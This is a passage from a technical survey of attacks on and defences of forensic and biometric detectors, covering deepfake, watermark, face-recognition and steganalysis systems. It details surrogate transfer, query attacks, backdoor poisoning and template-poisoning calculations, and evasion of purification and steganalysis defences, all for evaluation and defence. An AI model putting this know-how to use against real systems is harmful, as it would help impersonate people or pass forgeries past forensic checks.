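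The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard collection of methods, and CW-EOT, which searches for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise. The table shows how much the success rate rose when the surrogate and target shared a property and their other measured properties were held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design | +22 points | +13 points |
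| Same pretraining | +9 points | +21 points |
| Same training images | +3 points | +19 points |
| Same broad family of designs | +4 points | +7 points |

Pretraining matters because a network keeps many of the features it learns at that stage. An attacker can often guess which pretrained model a developer used, since many developers start from the same few public models.

With a single surrogate chosen at random, AutoAttack got an average of 7% of the fakes past the target and CW-EOT got 20%. Different surrogates worked on different images, so the average rose to 96% when Mamede and colleagues counted a fake as successful if any surrogate and either attack got it past the target. It was 64% after they excluded surrogates with the target's network design or its full set of training fakes. The 96% and 64% figures are upper limits for an attacker who gets no feedback.

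In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) found much stronger transfer between five detectors with different designs. An attack that misled its surrogate 99.6% of the time misled the other detectors 89.8% of the time. All five detectors were trained on the same image collection, which may explain part of the difference. The attack was also allowed to change pixels slightly more.

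A tester who picks an unsuitable surrogate can mistake poor transfer for security. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, changes computed on a detector that examines small patches fooled each of the other detectors at most 18.5% of the time, but changes computed on one CLIP-based detector easily fooled the other CLIP-based ones. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that attacks also transfer between reconstruction-based detectors with different training data or methods. A test should include several surrogates, at least one built on the same public model as the target. It should report both the average and the combined success rate across these surrogates, as when a test uses several attacks.

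Attacks on older forensic classifiers probably transfer less well than attacks on networks. The older classifiers use measurements chosen by hand, so one may measure gaps left by JPEG compression and another traces of resizing. Many of these measurements also involve rounding and counting, which give an attacker no useful gradient. Direct comparisons are scarce. In steganalysis tests by Tang and colleagues, adversarial stego images fooled the target network far more often than they fooled a steganalyser with hand-designed measurements. The attack in those tests transferred from a network to an older design, so the result is only weak evidence about transfer between two older designs.

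An attacker can also combine surrogates with queries to the target detector. *GradEscape* (2025) found that a detector of AI-written text's answers to 2,000 queries were enough to train a surrogate almost as useful to the attacker as the detector itself. In *TIGA*, Du, Bao and colleagues (2026) use surrogates to find promising changes to an image while a generator is producing it. They then try each change in both directions and use the target's scores to choose between them.

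### Defences borrowed from another field

Query attacks are similar across fields, so a defence from one field may work in another. Quiring, Arp and Rieck tested this in both directions in *Forgotten Siblings* (2018).

Researchers used a defence for classifiers to protect a watermark. In a sensitivity attack, the attacker tends to submit images that no honest user would, such as pictures full of random noise. The researchers therefore gave the watermark detector a second model, trained on ordinary variations of the marked picture, including compressed, brightened and denoised copies. If a submitted picture was too far from all of these, the detector gave a random answer.

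Without the defence, the Blind Newton attack removed the watermark from all 50 test images. When the defence set a suitable limit on the distance from ordinary copies, the attack removed none, and the detector treated no legitimate variation as an attack. The strictest limit wrongly affected 4.5% of legitimate variations. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the defence, for example by querying the detector only with plausible images.

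In the other direction, a watermarking defence was used to protect a decision tree from model theft. A decision tree is a classifier that sorts examples through a series of simple tests into final groups called leaves. To copy the tree, a thief has to query it with many examples close to the boundaries between leaves. The defence measures the share of a user's queries that fall near a boundary, and blocks the user when the average share exceeds 30%. Honest users never exceeded 20%.

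The researchers then let the thief hide each question among 40 random ones.

| Data set | Questions needed to copy the tree without the defence | Leaves copied with the defence | Leaves copied with 40 cover questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 108 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 871 | 20% | 46% |
| College | 2,216 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 4,804 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 9,615 | 11% | 11% |

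The defence worked fairly well on the larger trees, where random cover questions rarely landed in the right places. But a thief with half the training data could choose better cover questions and copied all five trees completely. These trees used at most 17 features, so the results may not apply to image detectors.

### Testing limits on scores and questions

To defend against these attacks, a detector's operator can give less information in each answer, limit the number of queries, or look for suspicious series of queries. Each measure also affects honest users, so a test should report the harm to them along with the security gain.

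| Measure | How to test it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the score | Repeat the query attack with yes-or-no answers | A fact-checker cannot tell a borderline file from a clear one |
| Round the score | Attack at several levels of rounding, and let the attacker search for the points where the rounded score changes | Small but real differences between files disappear |
| Limit the number of questions | Measure success at the limit, for one account and for many | Newsrooms with large batches have to wait, and rejected users may be locked out |
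| Monitor the questions | Use cover questions, several accounts and questions fixed in advance | The operator may block people who submit many similar files |

Hiding the score helps considerably but does not stop the attack. For face templates, it raised the number of attempts from about 50 to about 2,000 for the most efficient methods. Rounding the score is probably a weaker defense. In the linear example, rounding to whole numbers turns the scores 4.8, 5.4 and 5.6 into 5, 5 and 6, from which the attacker would estimate weights of 0 and 1. But if the attacker raises the first value by 100, the rounded score rises from 5 to 65, which gives the correct weight of 0.6. The attacker can also search for the points where the rounded score changes, since each one is a new boundary.

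Rahimi and colleagues suggested adding random noise to scores and decisions but did not test it. An attacker can average out independent noise by repeating a query. Quiring and colleagues report that watermarking researchers tried several kinds of randomness and concluded that these slow an attack but do not prevent it. Random decisions would also give inconsistent results to honest users whose scores are near the threshold.

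Rate limits on commercial services do little to stop attacks that need few requests. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on its paid ones. At those rates, 10,000 requests take about eight hours on the free tier and 17 minutes on a paid one, while 100 requests take five minutes and ten seconds respectively. Price is not a great obstacle either. *From Head to Tail* (2025) gives the cost of a commercial face recognition request as $0.001 or more, so 10,000 requests might cost as little as $10.

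A limit for each enrolled person is more useful. At 20 attempts a day, an attacker would need five days to collect 100 scores but 500 days to collect 10,000 yes-or-no answers. The limit should count all attempts, because an attacker who has found one accepted template could use it to reset a count of consecutive failures. It should also apply across accounts and devices. An attacker can lock a victim out by using up their attempts, so the operator needs another way to let the real user in.

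Most query attacks make repeated small changes to one image, so monitors usually look for series of nearly identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested a monitor on general image classifiers. On average, it detected attacks within 20 queries for one image collection and 45 for another. The test mixed the attacks with ordinary images and stills from video cameras, which also resemble one another. An earlier monitor, Blacklight, could not distinguish harmless series of similar images from attacks. A face recognition service would have the same problem when a customer takes ten selfies in a row.

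A monitor of this kind might miss the attack on face recognition by Kim and colleagues, because the attack's queries do not depend on earlier answers and use faces chosen to be as different as possible. To detect the attack, the operator would have to notice that someone was comparing many unrelated faces with the same enrolled person.

Monitoring a detector does not reveal the work an attacker does on a surrogate. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, Quiring and Rieck trained a network on about 13,000 images with a watermark and as many without. The network recognised the mark only moderately well, with accuracies of 87% and 75% on two test collections. Changes computed on it still removed the mark from all 450 images they attacked, with an average PSNR of 39 dB on one collection and 36 dB on the other. They used the real detector only to check the results, so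 they did not need to search along its boundary.

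## Corruption of training data and enrolled templates

Poisoning attacks corrupt a detector's training data or a biometric system's stored templates, whereas the attacks described so far alter the signal that the detector examines. After poisoning the system, the attacker may not need to alter the sample they want it to misclassify.

### Three aims

An attacker may want to raise a detector's overall error rate, get one chosen sample accepted, or plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the detector produce the output the attacker wants whenever a signal contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

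An attacker has to corrupt a lot of training data to raise a detector's overall error rate. In *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, Cao and Gong (2021) trained a detector on real and fake faces. Swapping 37.5% of the training labels lowered its accuracy by only 7 percentage points, but when they swapped half, the detector classified every face as real.

A backdoor required corrupting far less of the training data than swapping labels did. In one experiment, 5% of the training faces carried a chessboard pattern covering 0.1% of the picture and were labelled real. The detector then accepted every fake face with the pattern, whereas a detector trained on clean data ignored it. This is probably because the training data contains many correct labels that offset the swapped ones, but almost no examples that contradict the link between the chessboard and the label "real".

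In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make two spoof detectors accept one chosen fake, a face shown on a screen. They used a neural network to embed features of that face in pictures of live people, with almost no visible change, and then replaced some of the live training pictures with the altered ones. They call this a backdoor, although the trigger is one particular face image rather than a pattern an attacker could add to any fake.

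| Spoof detector and image collection | Injection rate | Chosen fake accepted | Average error on the ordinary test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW | 50% | 100% | 12.7%, 19.1% |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 100% | 2.6%, 2.0% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 43% | 8.4%, 8.0% |

The injection rate is presumably the share of live pictures replaced, since the attack alters only live pictures. Only someone who supplies most of the live pictures could reach such rates. The paper describes STDN's error as almost unchanged, but its table shows the error rising by half, which a careful developer might notice.

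### How accepted samples move a template

Many face recognition systems add accepted pictures to a user's template, because people age, grow beards and buy new glasses. An attacker can exploit this without breaking into the database. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues derived the shortest series of fake faces that takes over a template, under two update rules. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, gives the calculation for a template that is an average of n pictures:

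new template = c + (x − c)/n, provided that |x − c| ≤ d,

where c is the current template, x the new sample and d the largest distance at which the system accepts a sample for updating.

Real templates have many dimensions, but one is enough to show how the attack works, because the shortest attack follows the straight line from the victim to the attacker. Suppose the victim's template is at 0, the attacker's own face is at 12, n is 5, and d is 5 for both updating and logging in. The attacker's best first fake is at 5, the farthest point the system accepts, and it moves the template to 1. The next fake can be at 6, which moves the template to 2. After six fakes the template is at 6, and the system rejects the victim's usual face, at 0, because it is more than 5 away. After the seventh the template is at 7, and the system accepts the attacker's real face.

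Each fake moves the template by d/n, so the attacker needs

n(D/d − 1)

fakes, rounded up, where D is the distance between the two faces. Other update rules give very different numbers.

| What the system compares a new sample with | Fakes needed if d = 5 | Fakes needed if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Running average, n = 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Running average, n = 10 | 14 | 30 |
| Average of all samples so far, starting with 5 | 17 | 106 |
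| Closest of all stored samples | 2 | 3 |

If the average includes every past sample, each new fake has less influence than the one before. Comparing with the closest stored sample is the weakest rule, because each accepted fake extends the accepted region by the full distance d. A stricter threshold slows the attack under every rule, but it also rejects more of the changes in appearance that updating is meant to track.

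In Russu's experiment, with n = 5, nine fake faces turned the victim's template into the attacker's. As the attack went on, the system accepted the attacker's real face more often and the victim's less often. An attacker who had only a photograph of the victim and did not know the stored template also succeeded, but needed more fakes. The example covers one attacker and one victim, and the system used an old face recognition method.

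### Poisoning a modern face matcher

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, object to earlier work on the grounds that an attacker who can fool the camera with a printed face has no need to poison anything. They study an attacker who shows a live face wearing coloured glasses. The attacker computes a new pattern for the glasses at each step, so that the face gradually approaches the victim's in the matcher's measurements. The aim is lasting access without any glasses.

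They simulated the attack on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, adding the glasses digitally. Each victim had enrolled ten pictures, and the system kept every picture it accepted. The attacker knew the neural network but had only one photograph of the victim. An attack succeeded if the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the results for FaceNet, one of three networks tested.

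| Comparison with | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Average, with more weight on recent samples | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Closest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

The rules rank in the same order as in the one-dimensional calculation. The victims would have noticed little, because their own pictures stayed in the template and the system rejected them hardly more often than before. Lovisotto and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Biggio's group, where new samples replaced old ones, the victim's rejection rate passed 40% after five fakes and 90% after ten.

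When the attacker had to compute the glasses on a surrogate network, success after ten attempts fell to about 15%. In most failures, the system never accepted the altered face. An attacker who can write directly into the training data has a much easier task. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues undermined a FaceNet-based system by injecting a single crafted image.

### Backdoors in deepfake and voice detectors

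Developers often train deepfake detectors on public image collections. *Where the Devil Hides* (Yuan, Dong and Li, 2025) assumes that the attacker supplies such a collection but cannot influence the training itself. The backdoor triggers are faint and differ from picture to picture. They also depend on a secret passcode, so a supplier could sell access to the backdoor.

In the main test, the researchers added triggers to 5% of the training images, all of them real faces with correct labels. Eight detectors then accepted as real 90–98% of fakes whose trigger had the right passcode, while their accuracy on clean images changed by no more than two percentage points. To prevent other passcodes from working, the researchers also put triggers with wrong passcodes on half of the fake training images, which brought the altered share of the training set to about 30%.

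They also built the opposite backdoor by labelling real faces that contained the trigger as fake. The detectors then flagged about 99% or more of the real faces with the trigger. An attacker could use this to discredit genuine pictures.

How a detector gets its fake examples affects how easy it is to corrupt. In *Poisoned Forgery Face*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) added triggers to 10% of the training videos and left the labels correct. They measured success with a backdoor AUC, the chance that the detector scores a fake with the trigger as more authentic than a fake without it. A value of 0.5 means the trigger has no effect.

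| Detector | Source of its fake examples | Clean AUC, before and after | Backdoor AUC, same collection | Backdoor AUC, another collection (Celeb-DF-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Ready-made fakes | 0.851, 0.852 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| SBI | Blends of its real training faces | 0.923, 0.921 | 0.845 | 0.974 |
| Face X-ray | Blends of its real training faces | 0.789, 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.990 |

SBI and Face X-ray create their training fakes by blending real faces, so a trigger planted on a real face also appears on a fake one, and the detector sees it under both labels. Liang and colleagues got around this with a trigger that changes as much as possible under the slight shifts that blending introduces. The best earlier attack had reached only 0.68 on SBI. Training on self-made fakes therefore gives some protection against poisoning, but the results on Celeb-DF-2 show that this protection can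 almost disappear on other images.

Smaller shares of corrupted data can be enough if the labels are false. In *Real is not True*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) corrupted 0.5–2% of the data when using false labels and 5–20% when using correct ones. They report success rates of up to 100% with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. But they designed their trigger to fool a detector trained on clean data, so some fakes might have passed without any poisoning. A tester can check this by trying the trigger on such a detector, as Cao and Gong did.

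Voice systems are also vulnerable to corrupted training data. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one attack that used converted voices and succeeded 99.94% of the time with 1% of the training data corrupted. Another succeeded up to 98.9% of the time but needed 5–10% of the data corrupted, and its success varied with the emotion in the voice and the design of the network.

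### Steganalysers

There seems to be little or no published work on poisoning steganalysers. They are vulnerable in principle, because modern ones learn from examples of covers and stego images, as Barni and colleagues explain. For instance, a sender could add images that already contain messages to a public collection of supposed covers.

Backdoors may be harder to plant in steganalysis detectors than in deepfake detectors. Analysts usually make their own stego images by hiding messages in covers they collect, so a trigger in a cover would also appear in its stego version, much as it does with SBI and Face X-ray. Methods that adapt to a suspect's own pictures, like the filter of Abecidan and colleagues, could be a better target, because a suspect who expected this could publish misleading pictures. Both ideas would need testing.

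### Checking the data and the templates

A developer can record who supplied and labelled each training file and verify that nobody has changed it since publication, but this does not help if the supplier corrupted the collection before publishing it. Visual inspection may also miss the corruption. In a survey by Liang and colleagues, 74 participants saw signs of manipulation in 37% of fake faces with the new trigger, compared with 50–88% for five older triggers.

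*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) groups training samples by similarity and looks for poisoned groups. An attacker might avoid this kind of outlier test by spreading the poisoned samples among the normal ones, for example with triggers that adapt to each picture.

Biggio and colleagues proposed an outlier test that limits how far a template may move within its last k updates. If it moves farther, the system restores an earlier version. In Russu's example, this stopped the attack after four fakes, but Russu notes that an attacker can evade the test by taking smaller steps. In the one-dimensional example, if the template may move at most 3 in any four updates, an attacker who moves it by 0.75 each time stays within the limit and needs ten fakes instead of seven. A limit of 1 would raise the number to 28,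 but could also block a legitimate user who grows a beard.

Lovisotto and colleagues check the direction of template updates instead of distance. Poisoned samples all pull the template towards the attacker, so consecutive updates point the same way. Their check caught over 99% of attacks at the second poisoned sample. Its equal error rate was 5–8% overall and 11–15% when the genuine updates showed users in glasses. The check needs two updates to compare, but a system that uses the closest stored sample may admit the attacker after one. They did not test an attacker who varies the direction on purpose.

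A system can keep the original enrolment pictures as a frozen reference and require every new sample to resemble both them and the current template. In the example, no sample beyond 5 would then count, so the template could never move close enough to admit an attacker at 12. An attacker at 8 would still get in after five fakes placed at 5. A frozen reference also becomes outdated as the user ages, and it offers no protection if the enrolment picture was a morph. Asking for a PIN before each update, as Windows Hello did when Lovisotto and colleagues wrote, avoids the ageing problem but fails if the attacker knows the PIN.

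Testing a detector on clean hold-out data, meaning trusted samples not used in training, can reveal swapped labels because they raise the error rate. It is a poor way to find a backdoor because the detector behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. If the hold-out samples come from the same corrupted supplier, even a general rise in errors may stay hidden. For enrolled templates, the system could check whether it rejects the user's trusted pictures more often, but a phone has no such collection, and rejections barely rose in the attack with glasses.

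A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it with clean data. Yuan and colleagues tried four standard methods, including further training on clean images and pruning parts of the network. The backdoor that makes the detector accept fakes still worked 84–99% of the time. Strongly blurring the submitted picture almost disabled the trigger, but would also remove many of the fine traces that forensic detectors need.

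## Choosing defences and testing them again

Checking the training data and the templates does not stop an attacker who alters the signal. To counter this, a designer can change the training examples, the tests a signal has to pass, what the attacker knows about the detector, or the signal itself. The designer can also add a second detector that looks for signs of attack. Each defence depends on an assumption that a competent attacker will try to break first.

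| Defence | What it changes | Assumption an attacker will try to break |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary-aware training | The training examples | New attacks resemble those in the training data |
| Richer features, fused detectors | The number of tests a signal has to pass | No small change passes all the tests at once |
| Secret random features | The attacker's knowledge | The attacker cannot discover the selection or work around it |
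| Purification | The signal, before the detector examines it | The attacker cannot find a change that survives |
| Second detector | An extra test for signs of attack | The attacker ignores the extra test |

### Training on attacked examples

To make a detector adversary-aware, the designer attacks it, adds the attacked signals to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains it. Barni, Stamm and Tondi point out that this works only if the features can separate attacked signals from normal ones. The method also assumes that the attacker will keep attacking the old detector. In the five-round steganalysis contest, the sender attacked the retrained network instead, and the network missed nearly all the new messages. Training on the most damaging attack the designer can find partly solves this problem.

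Adversary-aware training can still make a new attack harder. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, compared two networks that read handwritten digits, one of which was trained on attacked images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with full knowledge needed changes of up to 0.17 to reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, and up to 0.47 for the retrained one.

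Training a detector on attacked signals takes much more processing time, because the designer has to compute the attacks during training, and it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary signals. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) reports an exception, using two related networks that recognise objects in photographs. The one trained with attacked images was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs (84.3% against 82.8%), and the same attack fooled it 71.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the other network.

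Forensic detectors may benefit less because the traces they look for are so faint. *Fragile Reconstruction* tested attacks on detectors that use reconstruction errors, and changes of up to eight brightness levels cut their accuracy to almost zero. Neither adversary-aware training nor purification solved the problem. The paper attributes this to reconstruction errors being too weak a signal to withstand the attack.

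### Adding features and detectors

Richer features can expose an attack that corrects only one statistic. Noise can repair a histogram, as in the attack on JPEG gaps, but a detector that also counts adjacent pairs of values may still detect the attack from abnormal pair counts. Barni, Stamm and Tondi describe detectors of contrast enhancement and repeated JPEG compression that use this idea.

Fusion, which combines several detectors that look for different traces, has some support from the RAID benchmark. When Eddoubi and colleagues computed an attack on any one of their seven detectors, its success rate against at least one of the other six was 7.5% or less. A system that flags an image whenever any detector flags it would have caught most of these images.

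An attacker who knows the detectors can target them all at once. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, did this for a deepfake competition. They generated 1,002 faces, then changed each pixel by at most two brightness levels to lower a weighted sum of the "fake" scores from 12 detectors. Eleven of the detectors missed at least 96% of the faces. The twelfth, which used noise filters from steganalysis, missed 83%, so a system that ran all 12 would still have caught at least one face in six. Detectors entered by other teams, whose designs the attackers did not know, missed only 58%.

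Fusion also combines the detectors' false alarms. If three detectors each flag 1% of genuine images and their errors are independent, a system that flags an image when any of them does will flag about 3%. A badly chosen rule can produce far more false alarms, as Kim and colleagues found with their entry in the competition's detection part. It combined two detectors and flagged an image if either gave a probability above 50% or both gave one above 4%. The system caught 99.4% of the organisers' deepfakes but accepted only 43–57% of real images.

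They had chosen the 4% limit because it caught 825 more fakes in their calibration set and caused only 392 more false alarms. But the set contained 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images, so the limit caught an additional 16.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged an additional 19.6% of the real images. It would therefore add more errors than it removes wherever real images are at least as common as fakes.

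### Keeping the choice of features secret

Suppose a detector measures four features of a picture and flags it when their average exceeds 2. A forgery scores 3 on each. The attacker picks the feature that is easiest to change and lowers it from 3 to −1. The average falls to 2, so the detector accepts the forgery. If the detector instead averaged two features chosen at random, it would still flag the forgery for three of the six possible pairs.

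*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to detectors of median filtering and local contrast enhancement. The detectors used the 686 SPAM features, developed for steganalysis, which describe how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another. With all 686, the detectors made no errors on 600 test images, but an attack with full knowledge always succeeded. With 20 features selected by a secret key, they missed at most 1.3% of unattacked manipulations. The attack designed against the full set then succeeded 29–59% of the time, depending on the manipulation and on how far past the threshold the attacker pushed each image.

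A success rate of 29% is still too high for many uses, though it may deter an attacker who has only one chance. The defence also assumes that the attacker cannot query the detector, since its outputs could reveal which features were selected. An attacker who knows about the defence could also train many detectors with different random selections and attack their average. Chen and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 detectors. The attack improved with the number of detectors, but did no better than the original attack on all the features. They tested it only on the features and did not produce altered images.

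In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) extended the method to features that a neural network learns. They attacked the original network, then tested the attacked images on detectors that used a random subset of that network's 1,728 features. The table shows the results for one network trained to detect resizing and one gradient attack.

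| Features used | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,728 (all) | 98.0% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 97.8% | 13.7% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 43.4% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 61.6% |

The loss of accuracy varied with the network. For a deeper one, using ten features reduced accuracy on unattacked resized images to 78.6%. In some other tests, the secret selection of features added nothing. A retrained detector for median filtering recognised 82% of the images from another attack even with all its features, because the attack did not transfer. Testers should therefore include a retrained detector without the secret selection, to measure how much of the gain comes from the selection. The attacker in this study knew nothing about the defence.

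### Removing the perturbation

Purification processes the signal before it reaches the detector and is intended to destroy the adversarial change. A simple purifier blurs the image or saves it as a JPEG. A more elaborate one, such as DiffPure from 2022, adds random noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes.

DiffPure looked strong at first. The table shows how accurately classifiers protected by DiffPure, or by close variants of it, labelled small photographs as researchers later improved the attacks.

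| Attack | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 71.3% |
| Best practice before 2024 | 51.1% |
| Full gradient, with many steps and random draws | 45.8% |
| Attacker also knows the random noise | 16.8% |
| Smooth changes, limited by visual similarity | 0% |

*ADBM* (2024) reports the first three figures, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the fourth. The fourth is too pessimistic for most real attackers, who cannot predict the noise, but it helps to explain how the defence works. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these purifiers mostly use randomness to hide the best direction of attack and do little to remove the change. The last figure, from *TARO* (2026), is for a different threat model, in which the attack spreads smooth changes over the image without a fixed limit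 per pixel. TARO's own purifier held up much better against that attack.

The designer also has to decide how much noise to add. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that long purification distorts ordinary images and lowers accuracy, while short purification makes the gradients easier to compute. Purification probably has a further drawback for forensic tools, since a purifier that removes faint adversarial changes may also remove faint traces of editing.

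### Purification as an alarm

Purification can also reveal an attack. If a light filter disrupts an adversarial change, the detector's score should shift sharply, whereas the score of an ordinary image should barely move. Kim and colleagues measured

shift = |f(T(x)) − f(x)|,

where f is the detector's raw score and T is a median filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels. They tested six deepfake detectors built on the same version of CLIP. In a small trial with the simplest of these, the average score moved by 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. When they converted the scores to probabilities, the difference disappeared, because the computer had rounded very high probabilities to almost the same number.

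Only one detector, EFFORT, worked well for all four sources of attacked images. The table gives the AUC for separating attacked images from unattacked ones.

| Source of attacked images | AUC, no further compression | AUC after JPEG compression at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' competition entry | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
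| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 |

At quality 70 or below, the shift was no longer useful. Kim and colleagues could not explain why EFFORT did so much better than the others. They also did not test an attack designed to evade the alarm. Such an attack could include the median filter in its calculation and look for a change that leaves both the filtered and unfiltered scores low.

### Looking for adversarial changes with steganalysis

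Schöttle and colleagues observed that adversarial examples resemble stego images because both contain small changes to individual pixels, which steganalysts had been detecting for decades. A sender can choose an embedding method that makes stego images resemble covers, but someone who attacks a digit classifier has to move an image of a 3 towards the images that the network classifies as an 8. A larger perturbation budget lets the attacker move the image farther, which makes it harder for even a retrained network to classify correctly but also makes it look less like any natural image. Steganalysis should therefore detect adversarial examples best at the large budgets where adversary-aware training fails.

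To test this, they adapted an early steganalysis method that predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

prediction = ½ × (sum of the four side neighbours) − ¼ × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

In a flat area where every pixel is 0.5, the prediction is 2 × ½ − ¼ × 2 = 0.5. If an attacker raises only the central pixel to 0.6, the prediction stays at 0.5 and the error is 0.1. The method averages these errors over the whole image, giving less weight to busy areas where prediction is difficult, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold to the highest average among 50,000 unattacked training images. This threshold produced no false alarms on the 10,000 test images.

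They attacked every test image at 50 different budgets, once for the ordinary network and once for the retrained one.

| Budget (scale 0 to 1) | Same budget in brightness levels | Attacks on the ordinary network detected | Attacks on the retrained network detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 53% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 100% | 5% |
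| 0.40 | 102 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 128 | 100% | 99.9% |

As they had expected, the filter began to work at about the budget where each network began to fail. They then combined the two defences by passing only unflagged images to the network. If a flagged attack counts as a success, the combination handled at least 50% of images correctly at every budget with the ordinary network, and at least 96% with the retrained one.

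These budgets are far larger than is usual in forensics. The filter detected nothing at 13 brightness levels, and most of the attacks on deepfake detectors described earlier needed eight or fewer. Handwritten digits on a plain background are also far easier to predict than photographs.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker knew everything about the network but did not account for the filter. The results suggest that an attacker could evade the filter by changing neighbouring pixels more uniformly, as attacks on the retrained network did, which made them harder to detect. In the example above, if the attacker raises all nine pixels to 0.6, the prediction also rises to 0.6 and the error is zero.

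Bonnet and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and the steganalyser SRNet. They trained SRNet on one simple attack, and it detected 93–95% of the images from four attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The most troublesome attack fooled the object classifier 88% of the time, but fooled both the classifier and SRNet only 5.9%  of the time.

They then approached the problem as an attacker would. An attack usually produces fractional pixel values, which have to be rounded before the file is saved. A change of 1.4 could become 0, 1, 2 or 3. The attacker can choose among these with a cost function from steganography, while checking that the image still fools the classifier. The most effective cost function favoured changing neighbouring pixels in the same direction. With it, SRNet's detection rate fell from 93.3% to 20.7%, and the attack fooled both networks 69.9% of the time. The distortion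 nearly tripled, but the researchers say it remained invisible.

This attacker did not use SRNet's gradients, so an attacker with a copy of SRNet might do even better. The defender could also improve by retraining SRNet on the new images, which Bonnet and colleagues left for later work. They concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than steganalysis helps the defender.

### Retesting the complete system

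After adding any of these defences, a tester should repeat the security test with an attack written for the new system:

1. Attack the complete system, including every filter, extra detector and random choice. The attack succeeds only if the signal passes all of them.
2. Check whether a flat or noisy gradient is misleading the attack.
3. Repeat the attack at several budgets, up to one where it should almost always succeed.
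4. Measure the error rates on unattacked signals again, including compressed and resized ones.

In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018), Liu, Zhang and colleagues used SPAM and a larger set of steganalysis features to detect attacks on object classifiers. The best attack they tried succeeded less than 3% of the time. They also argued that nobody could directly attack the detector in the usual way, since it was not a neural network.

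*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) attacks the classifier and the SPAM detector together. Minimising a weighted sum of their two scores often wastes some of the allowed distortion, because the attack may go far beyond what is needed to evade the detector while the classifier still recognises the object. The paper's attack therefore works on one target at a time, moving the image towards the wrong object and switching to the detector as soon as the classifier errs. It also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other target. For example, if the best step against the classifier is (3, 1) and the detector's score depends only on the second value, the attacker takes the step (3, 0).

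SPAM involves rounding and counting, so it has no useful gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting step with an approximation that has a useful gradient, and replaced the original feature classifier with a small neural network. The table gives the results for this defence and three others at a budget of about 2.5 brightness levels and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Defence | Attack success in earlier tests | Success of the new attack |
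|---|---|---|
| SPAM features | 3% | 98.8% |
| Traps planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% |
| Analysis of the classifier's internal activity | At most 13% | 83% |
| Comparison of two classifiers | At most 9% | 93% |

At a budget of eight levels, the attack on the SPAM defence succeeded every time. At the smaller budget, it succeeded 54% of the time even with a threshold that falsely flagged half of all unattacked images. Bryniarski and colleagues did not test the larger feature set, and they rebuilt the detector instead of using the original code. Their result is therefore mainly evidence against the claim that SPAM features are hard to attack.

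The second step differs for other defences. For a blur or JPEG filter, the tester can often assume that the filter leaves the image unchanged and use the detector's gradient directly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this fails for diffusion purifiers because they alter even clean images considerably. The tester then has to compute the gradient through the whole purifier and average it over many random draws, which can take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that even an attack using an approximation took about 2,000 GPU hours, largely to prepare its training data.

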